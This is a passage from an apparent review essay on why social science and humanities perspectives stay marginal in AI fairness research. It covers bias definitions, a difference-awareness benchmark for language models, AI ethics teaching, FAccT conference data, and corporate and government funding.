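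The figure of 82% sounds worse than it is, because a formula is also a definition, and often a precise one. The formula in the paper on images shows exactly what the researchers counted, but it doesn't explain why the numbers should be equal or whom an unequal set of images would harm. Blodgett and colleagues had asked researchers to explain both. Their survey had more than 1,400 citations by 2025, yet Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that referred to its advice when defining bias. Other researchers may have followed the advice without citing it, and a single figure for ten years cannot show whether definitions improved after 2020.

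The treatment of gender is clearer evidence that researchers can change how they describe bias without changing how they measure it. Of the 151 papers that studied gender bias, 138 considered only men and women. But 114 of those 138 acknowledged this as a limitation, often explaining that the available datasets recorded only two genders.

Decisions show even less sign of change. Although 163 papers introduced a new method of reducing bias or testing for it, only 20 included advice on using their findings in real systems. Papers are a poor record of what companies do, since a company may drop or alter a product without publishing its reasons. Still, developers who wanted to act on this research would often have to work out for themselves how to apply it.

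In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 AI research articles published since 2000 into 18 topics. Three concerned social and ethical bias, while the others concerned algorithms, data and particular applications. Technical and social conceptions of bias coexisted, and some researchers treated bias as a statistical setting to adjust. Jarrahi and colleagues want the field to develop a more cohesive understanding of bias. But technical and social researchers may be using the same word for different things, and someone who adjusts a statistical setting called "bias" has not necessarily misunderstood society.

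Other recent work suggests that usage varies between specialisms. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) reviewed papers on cross-cultural bias and found that 75% gave a concrete definition, but only 10% clearly identified people whom the systems affected indirectly. The 75% figure is far higher than Ghosh and Wilson's, but it does not prove progress, because the reviews cover different papers and may have used different standards.

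*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that the term "bias" is not enough to diagnose the peculiarities of language models. It proposes "positionality", a term social scientists use for how people's place in society shapes what they know. This is closer to what Zajko wanted, though "positionality" names a standpoint rather than an inequality.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Hanna and colleagues criticized fairness criteria for seeking sameness between groups that society treats differently. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) based a test for language models on a similar criticism. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that 32 rewarded models for treating every group alike.

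Treating groups alike is sometimes a mistake. One of their questions describes a clothing shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which item the shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the correct answer is the baseball cap. A model that treats the two alike will get the law wrong.

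Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, including the law. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One normative question is whether it is more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion than to assume the same of a man with a briefcase.

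They score a model in two ways. Let A be the number of times it picks the right group when there is a relevant difference, N the number of questions with such a difference, and W the number of times it picks a group when it should have treated both the same. Then

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions with a relevant difference, and wrongly picks a group in 200 questions without one. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that never distinguished between groups would score zero for difference awareness, although it could do very well on most older benchmarks.

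In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. The two that did best on popular fairness benchmarks scored at least 0.95 out of 1 there, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores apply only to that generation.

The team also tried instructions that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, such as telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. In nearly every case, these lowered difference awareness. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to report differences where they should have reported none.

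Sociologists had long criticised "colour-blindness", the view that people should ignore race, for hiding existing inequality. Wang and colleagues used that criticism to change both the technical definition of a fair model and the way to measure it. Their measure still simplifies the social concept. The questions are multiple-choice, many reflect American law or Western values, and the people who wrote them decided in advance which differences matter. A sociologist could object that a model may recognise a disadvantage without anyone doing anything about it.

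The team is open about the values involved and lets users choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose. Someone who opposes affirmative action, for example, can leave out the questions that assume it is right and still use those on the law. This makes the test easier to disagree with than one that presents equal treatment as neutral.

### Is a partial translation worth having?

Technical researchers can reply to their critics that a measurement need not capture a whole social concept to improve a system. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis is good evidence for this. They classified people by skin type, which is not the same as race, and used only two genders, but still found that commercial products were least accurate for darker-skinned women. A company could act on that result without settling what race is.

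Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup checks outright, and Hanna and colleagues think measuring race is important when looking for unequal effects. Every measurement leaves something out, so a critic has to show that the missing part matters for the task, as it would if someone used skin colour as the measure of race in a study of voting.

A partial translation of a social concept can also make things worse. Wang and colleagues tested instructions whose designers had reduced fairness to ignoring group differences, and these instructions led models to give false answers about the world. A team that borrows only part of a social concept should therefore test cases where the missing part matters.

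A useful check can also mislead people if it is named after the whole concept. A company that reports "intersectional fairness" may lead customers to think it has dealt with everything Crenshaw described. If it reported error rates for Black women instead, customers would know what it had tested and could ask about the rest.

In the invented hiring example, the employer could use the subgroup check to discover that its model rejects half of the qualified Black women, then adjust it to reject fewer. Those women would benefit even if nobody at the company had read any social theory. But if the model had learned from scores given by managers who underrated Black women, the employer would also have to examine how those managers decide pay and promotions, which a test of the hiring model does not cover.

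## What keeps social science and the humanities at the margins?

A sociologist and a computer scientist working on the same AI project have usually studied in separate departments. They publish for different readers and need different things from the project to advance their careers. These differences make any collaboration harder. Critical work is harder still, because a company or funder may welcome help with a problem but not want anyone to question the problem itself.

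### Separate courses on the same subject

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can’t Sit With Us*, analysed 254 courses on AI ethics at 132 universities.

| Department | Courses |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 83 |
| Engineering and mathematics | 28 |
| Information or library sciences | 54 |
| Philosophy | 31 |
| Communications and media studies | 28 |
| Law and business | 15 |
| STS | 5 |
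| Explicitly interdisciplinary | 4 |
| Other | 6 |

Computer science taught more of the 254 AI ethics courses than any other department, but the humanities, social sciences, law and business together taught about 52% of them. The problem was that departments mostly taught their own students. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, the law school, the information school, and the computer science and history departments each ran a course. Only five of the 254 courses had teachers from several disciplines or let students from different majors study together.

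Accreditation may contribute to this. The body that accredits US engineering programmes requires an ethics course, and 35 of the courses were compulsory, mostly for computer science students. A department that has to teach the course to all its own students has little reason to open it to others.

Raji and colleagues could get the full syllabus for only 84 courses. They found one course that acknowledged that disciplines use different methods, and only that course supplemented computational methods with methods from the humanities and social sciences. They found none that planned to discuss the limits of its own discipline.

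The reading lists rarely overlapped. Courses in the humanities and social sciences often assigned Safiya Noble's book on search engines and Virginia Eubanks's on automated welfare, which deal with the people who make decisions and the people who suffer from them. Computer science courses tended to assign books about engineers' responsibilities or about controlling systems that behave in unintended ways, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Raji and colleagues count Bostrom as having a computing background, although he is best known as a philosopher, so the division may depend as much on subject as on training. Journalism, such as ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, was more likely to appear on both kinds of list.

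Raji and colleagues think the usual remedy, teaching computer scientists more ethics, can backfire if a short course persuades students that they can handle both the technical and the social side of a problem alone. They call this imaginary expert an "ethical unicorn". They also point out that executives and salespeople make many of the decisions that lead to harm, sometimes without telling the engineers what a system is for, so even a conscientious engineer can't object. Raji and colleagues conclude that courses designed to improve individual morality have not noticeably changed how students later do research or build products.

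In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) reviewed 1,570 papers and sorted them by their authors' expertise. They found that many computer scientists had listed law as one of their fields, mostly because fairness has legal implications, but few of these papers dealt with any particular legislation. The computer scientists may have overestimated their knowledge of law, or they may just have chosen a database label carelessly.

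Later studies describe similar teaching. The essay collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) includes a study of syllabuses which concludes that most undergraduate computer science classes on ethics support the status quo, and adds that the computer scientists who teach them often have minimal training in ethics. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to help analyse syllabuses, and found that discussions of fairness mostly covered definitions, measures and ways to reduce unequal treatment, and that four institutions mentioned justice.

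A syllabus is an imperfect record of a course, since a teacher may spend an unplanned hour on the limits of fairness criteria. But if these studies are roughly right, universities prepare computer scientists better for instrumental collaboration than for critical work. A graduate who knows several fairness criteria can use a sociologist's advice about a faulty label, but may never have discussed whether a court needs a risk score.

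Some universities have brought the disciplines together in the classroom. At Harvard, philosophers teach parts of computer science courses in a programme called Embedded EthiCS. Students learn directly from a philosopher, but in a course that computer scientists designed. Raji and colleagues would go further and have students from different disciplines learn to work together.

### What each field publishes

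Lenders and Oloo also compared what computer scientists and lawyers write about fairness. Lawyers were much more likely to write about a single area of life, such as lending or health, which makes sense because each area has its own laws. For example, one legal scholar studied a US act from the 1970s that lets people see the loan records lenders hold on them. The act gives borrowers no right to see the other information that lenders increasingly use, such as social media profiles and browsing history.

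Computer scientists more often proposed general methods, and might test one on the COMPAS data without discussing courts. General methods are worth publishing because more researchers can use them, but their inventors can develop them without anyone who knows about courts. The share of fairness papers about a specific area rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023, so demand for knowledge of specific areas seems to be growing.

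FAccT, the field's main conference, tries to publish all these kinds of work. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer and colleagues classified the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021. They labelled 61.3% as science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 29.7% as humanities, social sciences or arts, and also 11.3% as philosophy and 9.9% as law. Papers on law, ethics and social science became more common over the four years. Most papers on fairness compared outcomes between social groups, and few asked whether a procedure was fair.

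Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated it 3.95 on average for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how having reviewers from many disciplines had affected the quality of reviewing. These scores did not seem to depend on the respondent's own field. Only 60 of the 918 people who received the survey answered it, though, so those with strong feelings may have skewed the averages.

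Several respondents suggested that experts should review papers from their own field, but another objected that this would create silos. Both had a point. A computer scientist might reject a good ethnography because it studied only one courthouse, while an anthropologist would know what the researcher could learn there. But if only anthropologists review ethnographies, computer scientists lose one of the few times they have to read one closely.

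The organisers have tried smaller changes. According to FAccT (2025), the conference's style of reviewing is typical of computer science and less common in other disciplines, so the organisers wrote guides to explain it. They also let researchers present a paper without publishing it in full, which helps those whose fields expect them to publish elsewhere. This option applied to 11 of the 218 accepted papers in 2025.

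The following year, the organisers began letting authors revise papers after review, as academic journals do. Reviewers asked for revisions to 304 papers and eventually accepted 216 of them (FAccT, 2026). Many papers improved, but the organisers do not break down the results by discipline, so it is unclear whether social scientists and humanities scholars benefited more than others.

Of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, 115 were mainly about evaluating systems. Another 40 were about power and practice, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about normative foundations (the moral ideas behind the field), which together is fewer than evaluation alone. These figures describe subjects rather than disciplines, and a sociologist can write about evaluation. They still suggest that scholars who want to discuss a system's purpose are a minority even at a conference that invites them.

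Relations between the disciplines may be better than the numbers imply. For *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) invited people involved in the conference to write short statements about it and vote on them. A majority agreed that the conference was doing well at fostering respectful exchange across disciplines, and a majority wanted more meetings between disciplines. In an earlier study by Laufer and colleagues, one respondent complained of hearing people speak with "true disdain towards engineers". The two studies asked different questions, so comparing them does not prove that people have become more respectful. The 128 voters also chose to take part, and they probably did not include people who had given up on the conference.

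Success at FAccT may not bring a scholar much closer to the rest of AI research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. It divided researchers into those who worked on AI ethics and those who worked on AI safety, which includes preventing advanced systems from escaping human control. It found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups.

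Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, not by their authors' training, so they did not measure how often social scientists work with computer scientists. But a sociologist well known for work on fairness may have few co-authors among safety researchers. One of Laufer and colleagues' respondents worried that FAccT itself contributed to this by drawing people who care about values away from the main computing conferences.

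### Careers that depend on one discipline

*On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines* (Dignum, Casey and colleagues, 2024) argues for agonistic interdisciplinary work, in which researchers challenge the assumptions of existing disciplines, but acknowledges that this is hard to do in a university. Academics advance by contributing to an existing discipline, whose members judge their work by that discipline's methods. Researchers who cross disciplines have to develop a method for each project and take time to learn what their colleagues consider good evidence.

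Universities also reward competition and individual excellence. Dignum and colleagues listed their seven names alphabetically and stated that everyone had contributed equally. That is a fair way to describe a collaboration, but it doesn't help a hiring committee find out who had the main idea.

This hinders instrumental work less, because each collaborator can still publish something their own discipline recognises. A computer scientist who borrows a better measure of need from health researchers can publish a more accurate model, and the health researchers can publish what they found about patients. A team that spends a year deciding that it asked the wrong question may have nothing to submit. The Leiden researchers could change their question partly because they had no deadlines, but a doctoral student with three years of funding might not take the risk.

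Dignum and colleagues would judge interdisciplinary research mainly by its benefit to society and by whether it moves debate beyond the status quo. If universities measured that benefit by counting products and patents, they would favour researchers who help companies build things. A sociologist who persuaded a court not to buy a risk score might have done more good, but she would have no product or patent to count. Dignum and colleagues base their argument on their own experience and earlier scholarship, and do not compare the careers of people who crossed disciplines with those of people who stayed in one.

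### Obstacles that scholars create themselves

Social scientists and humanities scholars are also partly responsible for the distance. In *Sociology's Stake in Data Science*, the sociologist Brandt (2022) examines ideas that technology companies developed with little help from sociology, although sociologists had worked on them earlier. An early data scientist at LinkedIn, trained in physics, proposed that the site recommend the contacts of a user's contacts. Georg Simmel had written about such triangles of acquaintance in 1908. Google's founders ranked a web page by how many other pages linked to it and how important those pages were. Social scientists had worked out the underlying mathematics decades earlier to study networks of people.

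Brandt thinks sociologists' conventions can keep them from seeing such opportunities. Sociologists write for debates within the discipline, cite its classic authors and value articles in leading journals above everything else. Brandt does not want to abolish these habits, which make research more rigorous. But Google's founders built a search engine as well as publishing a paper, and a sociology department would have known how to reward only the paper.

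Lack of technical skill is a weaker excuse than it used to be. In the 1970s, sociologists who wanted to analyse large networks needed access to their institution's computers. In the 1980s, readers who wanted an author's data or software had to send a cheque for copying and postage. Researchers can now download free software, data and teaching materials, but a sociologist still needs time to learn to use them and may get no credit for it from colleagues.

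Scholars may also disapprove of colleagues who work outside their discipline's usual bounds. Brandt recalls Paul Lazarsfeld, whose radio research project worked with government offices and private firms. Other scholars denounced the work as practical research without serious theory, and sociologists still argue about the episode. Raji and colleagues quote danah boyd, a social scientist at Microsoft, who called academic disciplines "brutally myopic" in how they judge people who leave the accepted path.

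A scholar can criticise AI from a distance and still satisfy her own department. Her article is finished once she has explained what is wrong, whether or not any engineer reads it. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues' survey asked whether FAccT wanted to be a community that "does stuff" or one that "complains about stuff". The complaint is unfair to critics who uncover harms that nobody else was looking for, but reasonable when applied to criticism that no developer could understand or use.

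A lack of technical knowledge can weaken critical work in particular. A sociologist in a service role can explain how people fill in a benefit form and leave the model to others. But to challenge the model's purpose, she needs to know which features the data scientists chose and which they could not avoid. Otherwise she cannot check any claim they make that something is technically necessary.

Dignum and colleagues also argue that the humanities and social sciences have mostly studied intelligence as a human property, and need new questions and methods to study artificial systems. This would require humanities scholars to revise their concepts in response to AI, just as they ask computer scientists to reconsider "bias".

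### Money from the companies under study

Scholars have one good reason to keep their distance from the technology industry. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that the industry's money can limit what researchers study even if nobody tells them what to conclude. Their main comparison is with tobacco. For decades, tobacco companies paid for research that did not threaten them, such as studies of heredity and cancer. The companies' lawyers then cited this research, which could be accurate and still help them, as independent evidence that scientists were unsure whether smoking caused disease.

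An AI company could pay for excellent research on equal error rates but none on whether its customers should be scoring people at all. Instrumental collaboration would flourish, and researchers who wanted to do critical work would have to find money elsewhere.

Medicine has strong evidence that industry-sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor. Young and colleagues cite many reviews that found this in company-sponsored trials, and two studies of professional meetings at which every industry-sponsored contribution favoured the sponsor. The evidence in computing is less thorough. Earlier research found that a large majority of academics who study AI ethics in leading US computer science departments had received money from big technology companies. This shows how common the conflict of interest is, but not how much it has changed their work.

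Young and colleagues therefore examine one case closely. Pymetrics sold software that assessed job applicants' behaviour. In 2021, FAccT published an audit of the software by researchers at Northeastern University. Pymetrics had funded the team and let it see source code that companies normally keep secret. In return, the team agreed to check only specific criteria the company had set. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

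Checking the code against the company's own criteria can still be useful to applicants, because outsiders usually can't inspect hiring software at all. But the agreement excluded questions that critical researchers would have wanted to ask, such as whether employers should judge people by this kind of test. The researchers who exposed the health-care algorithm were in a better position because they had a hospital's records and could find the problem before they began to work with the manufacturer.

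Researchers employed by a company depend on it even more. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues' survey said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Young and colleagues, for example, accuse Google of trying to censor a paper on the dangers of large language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote while working there. Google maintained that the paper did not meet its standards for publication.

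Young and colleagues want the conference to collect and disclose researchers' financial interests, as medicine does, make room for activists who can speak directly about harm, and encourage open disagreement. Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce, but it only warns readers about a conflict of interest and doesn't fund the research that companies won't.

Academics have also tried refusing the money. In 2018, researchers from Cardiff and Amsterdam withdrew from a privacy conference because its sponsors included Palantir, a data company that worked for US immigration authorities. Their protest grew into a campaign for conferences to adopt rules on sponsorship.

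Refusing corporate sponsorship could make it harder for some people to attend FAccT. Voters in Dudy and colleagues' study disagreed on how much corporate money the conference should accept, but when someone proposed minimising sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees, 72% voted against and 3% in favour. Without that support, the conference could lose the activists and scholars from poorly funded departments whom Young and colleagues want to hear from. A conference that gives up corporate money therefore needs another way to pay for their travel.

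### Ethics jobs in companies

Social scientists might have more influence if companies hired them to work on ethics. *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* (Bartolo and Thomas, 2022) reports that a growing number of advertisements for AI ethicists required a computer science degree. This excludes many of the people who know most about how a system affects society. The requirement also fits Mussgnug's complaint that people treat applied AI as a separate field, since an employer who does so will look for an AI specialist first.

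Social science and the humanities can remain marginal even in companies that employ people to work on responsible AI. Bartolo and Thomas describe other researchers' interviews with 26 people who did this work in industry. The interviewees said their employers gave qualitative research low priority, and some said their employers judged work on fairness by measures related to revenue.

Qualitative research is easy to overlook because it often concerns differences that averages hide. Bartolo and Thomas imagine a study of whether AI makes doctors less attentive. Researchers could measure eye contact in many appointments and find no overall change. In interviews, some patients might say their doctor now ignored them, while others noticed no difference or thought their doctor paid more attention. A company that looked only at the average would conclude the product was harmless and would not learn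 which patients needed help.

Judging ethics staff by revenue discourages critical work most. An employee who makes a face-recognition product work for more customers may increase sales, so her employer can reward her for reducing bias. If she advises against selling it to the police, she loses the company money, and it may lose more if her argument is stronger. Her employer could avoid this by judging her on the harm she prevents, but it would first have to accept that cancelling a product can be a success.

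According to Brandt, all the major technology companies employ data scientists with sociological training, as well as qualitative researchers, though sometimes only in response to public criticism. But critical work depends on whether these employees join a project before its managers decide what to build, and on whether anyone has to answer their objections.

### Funders and governments

Public money can free scholars from relying on companies, but it often comes with a division of labour. Dignum and colleagues trace a common model to the Human Genome Project, whose funders also paid for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. In this model, scientists develop the technology, while lawyers, ethicists and social scientists examine the consequences. The model has given many scholars work they would not otherwise have had. It also places them "downstream", where they can comment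 on a technology but have little say in its design.

In the Bristol misinformation project, the social scientists joined too late to change the detector's purpose. A funder who wanted critical work could pay a mixed team to spend its first months choosing the problem, and agree in advance that the team may recommend building nothing. Programmes such as Doing AI Differently at least invite humanities scholars to raise such questions.

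Governments can also withdraw their support. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) says that institutional support for teaching AI ethics is inconsistent and often depends on politics, citing recent events in the United States. Other examples are the withdrawal of US guidance on AI bias in schools and the White House's instructions to NIST.

Changes like these probably make critical work harder to fund than instrumental work, though researchers can still study bias. They could describe correcting the health-care algorithm as a more accurate way to find sick patients, which a government of any party might support. Researchers working on settler colonialism would have to give up much of their argument to describe their project in such neutral terms.

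The field's own politics make it more vulnerable. Of the 54 people who described their political views to Laufer and colleagues, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Laufer and colleagues, who place themselves on the left, say this lack of political variety was one reason they did the study. A government that disliked research on AI ethics could use these figures to dismiss it as partisan. The lack of variety may also weaken the research itself, because a team of sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists who all vote the same way may question a developer's assumptions thoroughly and still overlook the ones they all share.
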